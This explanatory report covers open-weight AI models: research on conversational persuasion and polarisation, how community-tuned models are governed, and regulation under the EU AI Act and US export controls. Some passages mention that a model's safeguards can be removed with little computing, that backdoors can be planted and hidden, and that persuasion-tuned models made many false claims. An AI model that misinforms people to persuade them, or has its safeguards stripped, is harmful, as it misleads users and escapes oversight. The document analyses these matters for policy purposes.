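The experiment was deliberately extreme. Real audiences are seldom divided 90 to 10, and with gentler training the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3–4% of questions. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience for comparison. The questions were also about opinions, and people who disagree about taxes can still agree on the unemployment rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared facts.

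### How persuasive can a small model be?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the third step. In three studies, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared them with people who had no such conversation.

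Post-training made some models up to 51% more persuasive. The researchers tried two methods on open models. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no significant difference. In the second method, the model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and another model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This method added 2.3 points on average. It raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

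In the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems." But the small model did not match the large one by itself, because a second model, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, chose the replies. A group would need a similar model of its own to choose replies, and the researchers trained theirs on more than 56,000 conversations.

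A large developer can influence people more with less effort. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably about the same size. That difference is larger than the estimated gain from training a leading model with 100 times as much computing power. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

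The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, many of them wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A group that tuned a model to win arguments could therefore end up misinforming its own members.

### From persuasion to division

An experiment in which models persuade people doesn't show that the models divide society. If support for a policy averages 70 points in one group and 30 in another, and a conversation moves people by 9 points, the gap between the groups could widen, narrow or stay the same, depending on which way each group moves.

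| What the models argue for | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Each group's own side | 79 | 21 | 58 |
| The other group's side | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| The policy, in both groups | 79 | 39 | 40 |

The same persuasive power can widen the gap, narrow it or leave it unchanged. The outcome in the second row is also less likely than it appears in the table, because people who already agree with a position have less room to move towards it. In the UK experiment, people who initially disagreed with the position moved 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4 for all participants.

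In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats who talked with a conservative-leaning model became more supportive of conservative positions, while Republicans who used the same model did not change significantly. Democrats who used a liberal-leaning model moved further from conservative positions. A model that leans the same way as its users can therefore sometimes push them further from people with different politics, at least in the short term.

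The evidence on facts is more reassuring. In a study by He and colleagues, 705 US adults checked news headlines with two chatbots, one using left-leaning news sources and the other right-leaning ones. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the bot's politics differed from the user's. But people also believed the bots when they were wrong. Both bots ran on a leading OpenAI model with web search and were set up to check claims, so the result may not hold for a model that a group has tuned to defend its beliefs.

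A chatbot doesn't necessarily bring people together either. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found no evidence that talking with a model narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, although organised discussions among citizens had done so. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that were labelled by party and either agreed or disagreed with the user. It reports less polarisation when a bot behaves differently from what people expect of its party. A political group that wanted to avoid an echo chamber could have its model sometimes argue against the party line.

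All these studies measure short conversations or simulate longer periods. None follows groups that have used their own tuned models for years. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would hold long political discussions with AI if nobody paid them.

Hosted chatbots can divide people too. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six commercial assistants in 7,500 conversations with simulated users who differed only in their stated politics. It concludes that hundreds of millions of people now get political information tailored to what the system has learned about them. Those who fear division can reply that a central provider could at least correct this. When Törnberg and colleagues replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole population, the share of questions on which copies of one model differed fell from 32% to 4%. A provider could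 make this change with one decision, whereas thousands of separate groups would each have to agree to it.

### Members who never voted for the rules

A model that frees a group from a technology company's control may also give the group's leaders more power over its members. Suppose a religious school with 600 pupils tunes a homework helper to follow the school's teaching on marriage and sex. The nine governors approve the rules, which some teachers and many pupils disagree with. Because the pupils have no vote, even a voting method that protects minorities would not help them.

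Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. The law sets the first, the organisations that provide the model or the application set the second, and the user sets the third. A lower tier can't override a higher one. The school would be in the second tier, so a pupil could ask for shorter answers but couldn't unblock a subject. Kirk and colleagues count greater autonomy among the benefits of personalised models, but they have in mind users who adjust their own model, whereas here the governors adjust it for the pupils.

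Leaving is the simplest protection, but some people can leave more easily than others. A teacher can resign, though that means losing a salary, while a pupil of 14 can't change schools without a parent's agreement. Leaving the school's model is much easier than leaving the school, since the pupil may be able to open ChatGPT on a phone. That works only if the school doesn't require its own model for marked work or punish pupils for using others.

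A pupil can appeal only if they know that a rule affected the answer, and a tuned model might leave something out without indicating it. The school could publish its rules, have the model indicate when one prevents it from answering, and let somebody other than the governors hear complaints. That person would need to look at the rules as well as the answers, because two answers can look equally reasonable even when the models gave weight to different values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one field, models that followed an organisation's way of deciding to very different degrees still reached similarly accurate results.

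Children need protection that exit and appeal don't give them. Parents may reasonably choose a religious education, but a child who is being abused or is thinking about suicide needs an answer whatever the school teaches, and a way to reach someone outside the school. Privacy is also more complicated than for the advice charity. A model on the school's own computer keeps pupils' questions from a technology company, but staff may be able to read them. A pupil who wonders whether they are gay might be safer asking a model run by an outside company. The school could reduce this risk by not keeping records of conversations, or by telling pupils exactly what it keeps.

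### Shared limits with local choice

Several designs fall between a single model for everyone and a separate one for each group.

| Design | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One hosted model that users can adjust | The provider sets the range, and users choose within it | One company can narrow the range for everyone |
| A shared model that consults community models | Each community trains its own model, and a central one combines the answers | Whoever runs the central model can favour some communities |
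| Shared limits with local choice | A wider body sets a few limits, and each group decides the rest | Groups have to accept the wider body |
| Separate models | Each group decides everything | Nobody can step in to protect outsiders or members |

Modular Pluralism, a research system from 2024, is an example of the second design. According to *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), it combines a general model with models for particular communities, and uses another model to summarise their answers. A town could use something similar to show residents how shopkeepers, cyclists and bus users see the high street, but each community would have to trust the summary.

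The third design seems the most promising for groups like the school. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises an argument for it by Alex Chalmers, that decentralisation works only within a framework that sets limits and allows intervention when something goes wrong. For the school, the limits might be that the model must give accurate answers about safety, must not hide that it has rules, and must not help anyone to hurt people outside. The governors could decide everything else, including what the model teaches about marriage.

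It is harder to say who should set the limits. Kirk and colleagues reserve the first tier for content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material and threats of violence. Voters in a democracy can change the law, but a government can also use legal limits to silence critics, as DeepSeek's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen protests illustrates. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that models could express different political views within "the limits of liberal democratic values", which would exclude fascism. A strict religious school might be unsure whether its own teaching fell within those limits. Groups with different beliefs would find it easier to accept a short list of limits against serious harm.

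Even Buterin would accept a central limit in an emergency. If legal liability were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two. In one version, large AI machines would stop unless three international bodies all approved every week. Consumer laptops would be exempt, so small groups could keep running their own models while the largest developers paused.

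The legal limits in the three-tier scheme are harder to enforce when groups hold the weights. Kirk and colleagues want the model provider to enforce these limits, which it can do if it hosts the model. But the school could retrain a downloaded copy to remove them. The limits would then bind the school only if someone could hold it responsible.

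## Which rules can reach models that anyone can copy and change?

A rule works only if it applies to somebody who can be made to obey it. For an altered open-weight model, that could be the upstream developer, the model hub, the company that rents out computing power, the group that alters the model or the person who uses it. Upstream developers are few enough for governments to watch closely, but nothing they do after publishing the weights affects copies that people already have. Rules can still apply to users at that point, but there may be millions of them, and nobody sees what they do at home.

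### The upstream developer

Only the upstream developer can test a model before anyone else has a copy. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on such developers since August 2025. Under the Act, their models are "general-purpose", and whoever puts one on the EU market under their own name is its "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that does only one narrow job may not count, so Te Hiku's speech-to-text model would probably fall outside the definition however many operations its training took.

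A provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

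To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. Some models that people call open source do not qualify because their licences forbid commercial use or cap the number of users.

The exemption also does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test for serious dangers, report incidents and guard against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. By the earlier estimate, training the larger version of Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

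Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules and to order a model's withdrawal. Withdrawal would end everyone's access to a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would only remove the official download page, and people could keep using the copies they already had.

The United States relies on voluntary testing. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes an executive order that President Trump issued on June 2, 2026. The order rules out mandatory licensing and tells agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three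 unnamed people familiar with it.

If open models are exempt, the government would examine closed models, which a provider can still withdraw, but not open ones, which nobody can. The exemption is easier to defend while open models are less capable than the leading closed ones, and it would make little sense for an open model that matched them.

Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, want to make testing compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to "covered" models before releasing them, and again before deploying versions with "substantial modifications". The agency would have 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow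 its recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

The effect on small groups would depend on whose modifications the rule covered. If it applied to anyone who altered a covered open-weight model, a firm that retrained its model every month would have the next version ready before the last one had been reviewed. If it applied only to the original developer, a stranger could remove the safeguards from a tested model the day after its release without a new review. The advice charity's model, with 8 billion weights, would probably be too weak to be covered either way.

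The bill had gone to two House committees by mid-November. If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more reporting of safety incidents. They consider it unclear what form AI legislation will take.

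### Can a government stop a developer from publishing weights?

The US government has used export controls to restrict access to AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable 5 returned on July 1 with more safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions. The department's claim that giving somebody access to a model counts as an export is novel, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

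The order worked within hours because one company controlled the servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Existing US rules would not prevent publication. A rule from January 2025 required licences for exporting the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The Trump administration isn't enforcing even that rule, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*.

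A new rule could require developers to get a licence before publishing a model. Just Security objects that developers would then have to check who their users were, which would destroy open access. It adds that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States, and recommends deciding model by model. That would suit small groups better than a general rule, because most of the models they can run are unlikely to worry governments.

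A licensing system could also conflict with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In 2000, in a case arising from the dispute over encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This reasoning extends less clearly to weights, which nobody can read, although researchers do publish them to share their work. Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In 1965, the Supreme Court required film licensing systems to provide a quick decision and prompt review by a court. The deadline in the American AI Security Act would meet the first requirement.

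### The model hub

Most people download open models from a few hubs, so a hub can make a harmful model much harder to find. Under the AI Act, the developer who uploads a general-purpose model is its provider, and the hub is not. EU law treats hubs much like other sites that store users' files, so they have to act on reports of illegal material but do not have to check every file in advance.

The model hub Civitai stopped hosting models of real people in May 2025, the month it lost its card-payment processor, so payment companies may have influenced it as much as any law did. In July it blocked UK visitors rather than comply with the country's Online Safety Act. The ban on models of real people seems to have made such models harder to find. The UK block was weaker because it did not affect files people had already downloaded, and visitors can get round it with software that makes their computer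 appear to be in another country.

Payment companies can act faster than a court, but they don't have to hear appeals or separate illegal pictures from lawful ones. A hub that can no longer take payments might close, and harmless adapters would disappear along with the harmful ones.

Hubs also have trouble judging language models. An adapter named after an actress is easy to recognise, but either a novelist or a fraudster might use an uncensored language model. A hub could reasonably remove only the models that their makers advertise for crime, but it would miss those made for crime and described neutrally.

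Better records would help honest users more than bans would. Hugging Face lets people who upload a model name its base model on the model card, the page that describes it, but they can leave this out or get it wrong. The paper that proposed a rewritten Apache licence for weights also argues, as its title announces, that current model cards are insufficient for governing altered models. A useful record for the advice charity's model might contain:

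- the exact base model, with the hash of its file
- the licences of the base model and of the charity's own changes
- a description of the training examples and of how the advisers checked them
- the results of the same safety tests before and after training
- the name of somebody who deals with reports of faults

With such records, an upstream developer that found a fault in its model could warn the developers of every model descended from it. The public could also have learned from the records that Cursor's model came from Moonshot's, instead of relying on an independent developer to discover it. Someone who planted a backdoor would lie on the form. A hub could catch some false claims about ancestry by comparing weights, because a fine-tuned model usually stays close to its original, but the comparison would not show how the training had changed the model's behaviour.

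### The company that rents out computing

Governments can trace advanced chips more easily than model files. Lau and colleagues report that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Some members of Congress want to go further. Under their updated AI OVERWATCH Act, companies could no longer sell China the most advanced chips or let Chinese customers use them remotely, and the ban would have no end date.

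Anthropic supports chip controls and argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. If this is right, tighter controls would also slow the development of the Chinese open-weight models that many small groups build on. These groups could keep their existing copies but might have to wait longer for better ones.

These controls hardly affect people who alter models. The charity's training run takes 36 minutes on one card, and removing a model's safeguards also takes little computing. A cloud company could find jobs this small only by inspecting nearly every customer's data, including letters from the charity's clients. Someone with a gaming card at home can run them without a cloud company.

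Cloud companies have more influence over people who run the largest open models, because few of them own a server that can run one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers focus more on firms that provide access to models. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly thinks that the debate focuses too much on chips and too little on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools. A cloud company could close the account of a customer who used a trillion-weight model to attack a hospital, but it could do nothing about a model with 3 to 8 billion weights running on a laptop. Models without safeguards are most commonly that smaller size.

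### The group that alters the model

A group that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses the computing involved:

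operations used for the modification > 1/3 × operations used to train the original model

If a group does not know how much computation was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The table shows the test applied to the charity's 4.5 million tokens of training text. The second row uses the smaller version of Apertus, which took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train (6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens).

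| Base model | Threshold | Charity's training run | Times below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, original figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 150,000 |
| Apertus with 8 billion weights | 2.4 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | About 1.1 million |
| 405 billion weights and systemic risk, original figure unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | About 300,000 |

To reach the threshold with Apertus, the charity would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens, a third as much text as the model's developers used. Even then, it would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold.

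The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the one-third test. (The law firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's own page gives July 18, 2025.)

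The amount of computing used to change a model is easy to calculate but is a poor measure of danger. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o misaligned. Merging two models takes hardly any training computing, as does the kind of alteration that stops a model from refusing requests. Several people can also alter a model in turn without any of them using close to a third of the computing that trained the original. Because the one-third figure is only an indication, the Commission could still argue that a change was significant even if it took little computing, but it would have to find the person who made it.

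A much lower threshold would not solve this problem, because someone who removed safeguards for criminal purposes would ignore the rules. It would also bring the charity, village archives and thousands of hobbyists under them. The high threshold is therefore sensible for harmless groups, as long as other laws deal with harmful uses.

### High-risk uses

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, including some in education, employment, law enforcement and border management. These rules depend on what a system is for, so the charity could fall under them even if it had never trained a model. The Omnibus postponed the rules until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

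Suppose the charity uses its model to score applicants for an adviser job. Mayer Brown reports that draft guidance from the Commission treats ranking candidates as high-risk. Leaving the final decision to a person may not change this, because a specific recommendation can be decisive. A tool that only checked the job advertisement for discriminatory wording would not be high-risk.

Similarly, if an adviser uses the model to explain benefits rules to a client, the charity is probably outside the high-risk category. But if a local authority pays the charity to use the model to assess who qualifies for essential public assistance, the system would generally be high-risk.

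The charity should also state what the model is for and what staff must not use it for. Under the draft guidance, if a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose. If clients talk to the model directly, the charity must also make sure they know they are talking to AI, a duty that took effect in August 2026.

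### The final user

Rules on users can apply to any model, whoever trained it. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual depictions of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made to produce such material, systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, and "deployers" who use a system to produce it.

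The ban probably leaves gaps. The AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete system, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist who uploads a deepfake adapter has supplied a prohibited system. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A person who uses AI at home to make sexual pictures of a colleague may therefore fall under ordinary criminal law instead of the Act.

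In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not cover the adapter that produced them. In 2025 the British government proposed making it illegal even to possess an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse material, which would cover the file itself. The police would still have to find the file, perhaps on a computer seized for other reasons, but they could act without proving what somebody had made with it.

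Civil liability matters more to well-meaning groups. Suppose the charity's model gives a tenant the wrong deadline for challenging an eviction, and the tenant loses the flat. The European Commission proposed special liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, so a court would mostly apply national law on negligence or contracts. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the charity could not expect that defence to work either.

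The charity would also find it hard to pass the cost on to the upstream developer. Open licences normally exclude warranties, and the developer could argue that the charity's own training had caused the mistake. A record of tests before and after training would be useful evidence of whether it had.

The EU's new product liability rules cover software and apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so they would not cover much of the harm from bad advice about debt.

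### Would a ban on Chinese models work?

US officials have so far stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It reports that the Treasury and a White House office have discussed a milder plan, under which US companies that use Chinese models would have to say so on their websites. The government hopes this would discourage them from doing so. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

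The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1, would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices and stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill had gone to a House committee by mid-November and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. A small firm that sells software to an agency would need to know whether its base model descended from a Chinese model such as Qwen, even if the firm had downloaded it under another name.

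In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a general ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A government could audit large companies and tell hubs to remove certain files, but it could not find most private copies. It would also have to decide how much retraining or merging turns a Chinese model into a different model.

Anthropic points out that a ban on use by US businesses would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. The advice charity, however, would obey the ban and lose its model. A ban might still protect companies from hidden faults in the models, but so would testing the models or limiting what they can do.

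Restricting American open models could backfire. A Just Security article argues that shutting down their development would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. A Lawfare article also argues that denying technology to rivals does not keep the United States ahead. Chip controls may well delay competitors, as Anthropic expects, but users denied American weights can still use those from other countries.

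### Testing, trades and adaptation

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to the industry letter in defence of open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Google and OpenAI signed it after first abstaining, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. Besides security, the letter stresses competition and control, arguing that customers with open weights can avoid dependence on one provider and keep the knowledge they have built up. Those are the charity's reasons too. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

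Anthropic agrees with the letter on competition and control. It says the mandatory tests it wants would be effective only if they also covered China's models. It also wants action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, is unconvinced. The full headline of his article, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), adds that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". He regards distillation as learning, not theft, and notes that Anthropic itself had to pay a large settlement over pirated books. He also expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and therefore thinks US restrictions would ensure that people built on foreign ones.

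Masnick has a point about testing, because a mandatory test can amount to a ban on a particular model. If an open-weight model fails, its developer may have no lasting fix except to keep the weights private. But this would affect only models capable enough to need testing. Amodei speaks favourably of proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, and these should include most of the models a charity can run.

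Tech Policy Press has published a similar view: a ban would be a terrible idea, but developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The disagreement is therefore mostly about who sets the threshold for testing and what happens when a model fails. Small groups could lose models they use if the threshold is too low, but raising it might allow a dangerous model to be released.

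Leading US developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Small groups could then plan ahead, and they might get more permissive licences. Among open models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases have an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. But developers could decline, and the institute accepts that few models would be good enough to compete with China's, safe enough to publish and unlikely to give away trade secrets.

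Other governments have reason to worry about depending on either country. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the future of open weights as a question of AI sovereignty, which broadly means a country's ability to use and control AI without another's permission. The National Law Review reports that at a summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Anthropic's models had become unavailable that month. A French hospital that had downloaded a model's weights would have kept its model, no matter who had trained it.

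Others want to prepare society for models that are already public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* for combining technical safeguards, new standards and better preparedness. Truth on the Market supports spreading defensive AI tools widely and dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Preparedness could mean repairing software faster, removing sexual deepfakes within hours and having DNA manufacturers check what their customers order.

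These measures protect people whichever model an attacker uses, and they don't require anyone to recall a released model. But they take time and money, so relying on adaptation alone would be risky if open models could soon help a beginner make a pathogen.
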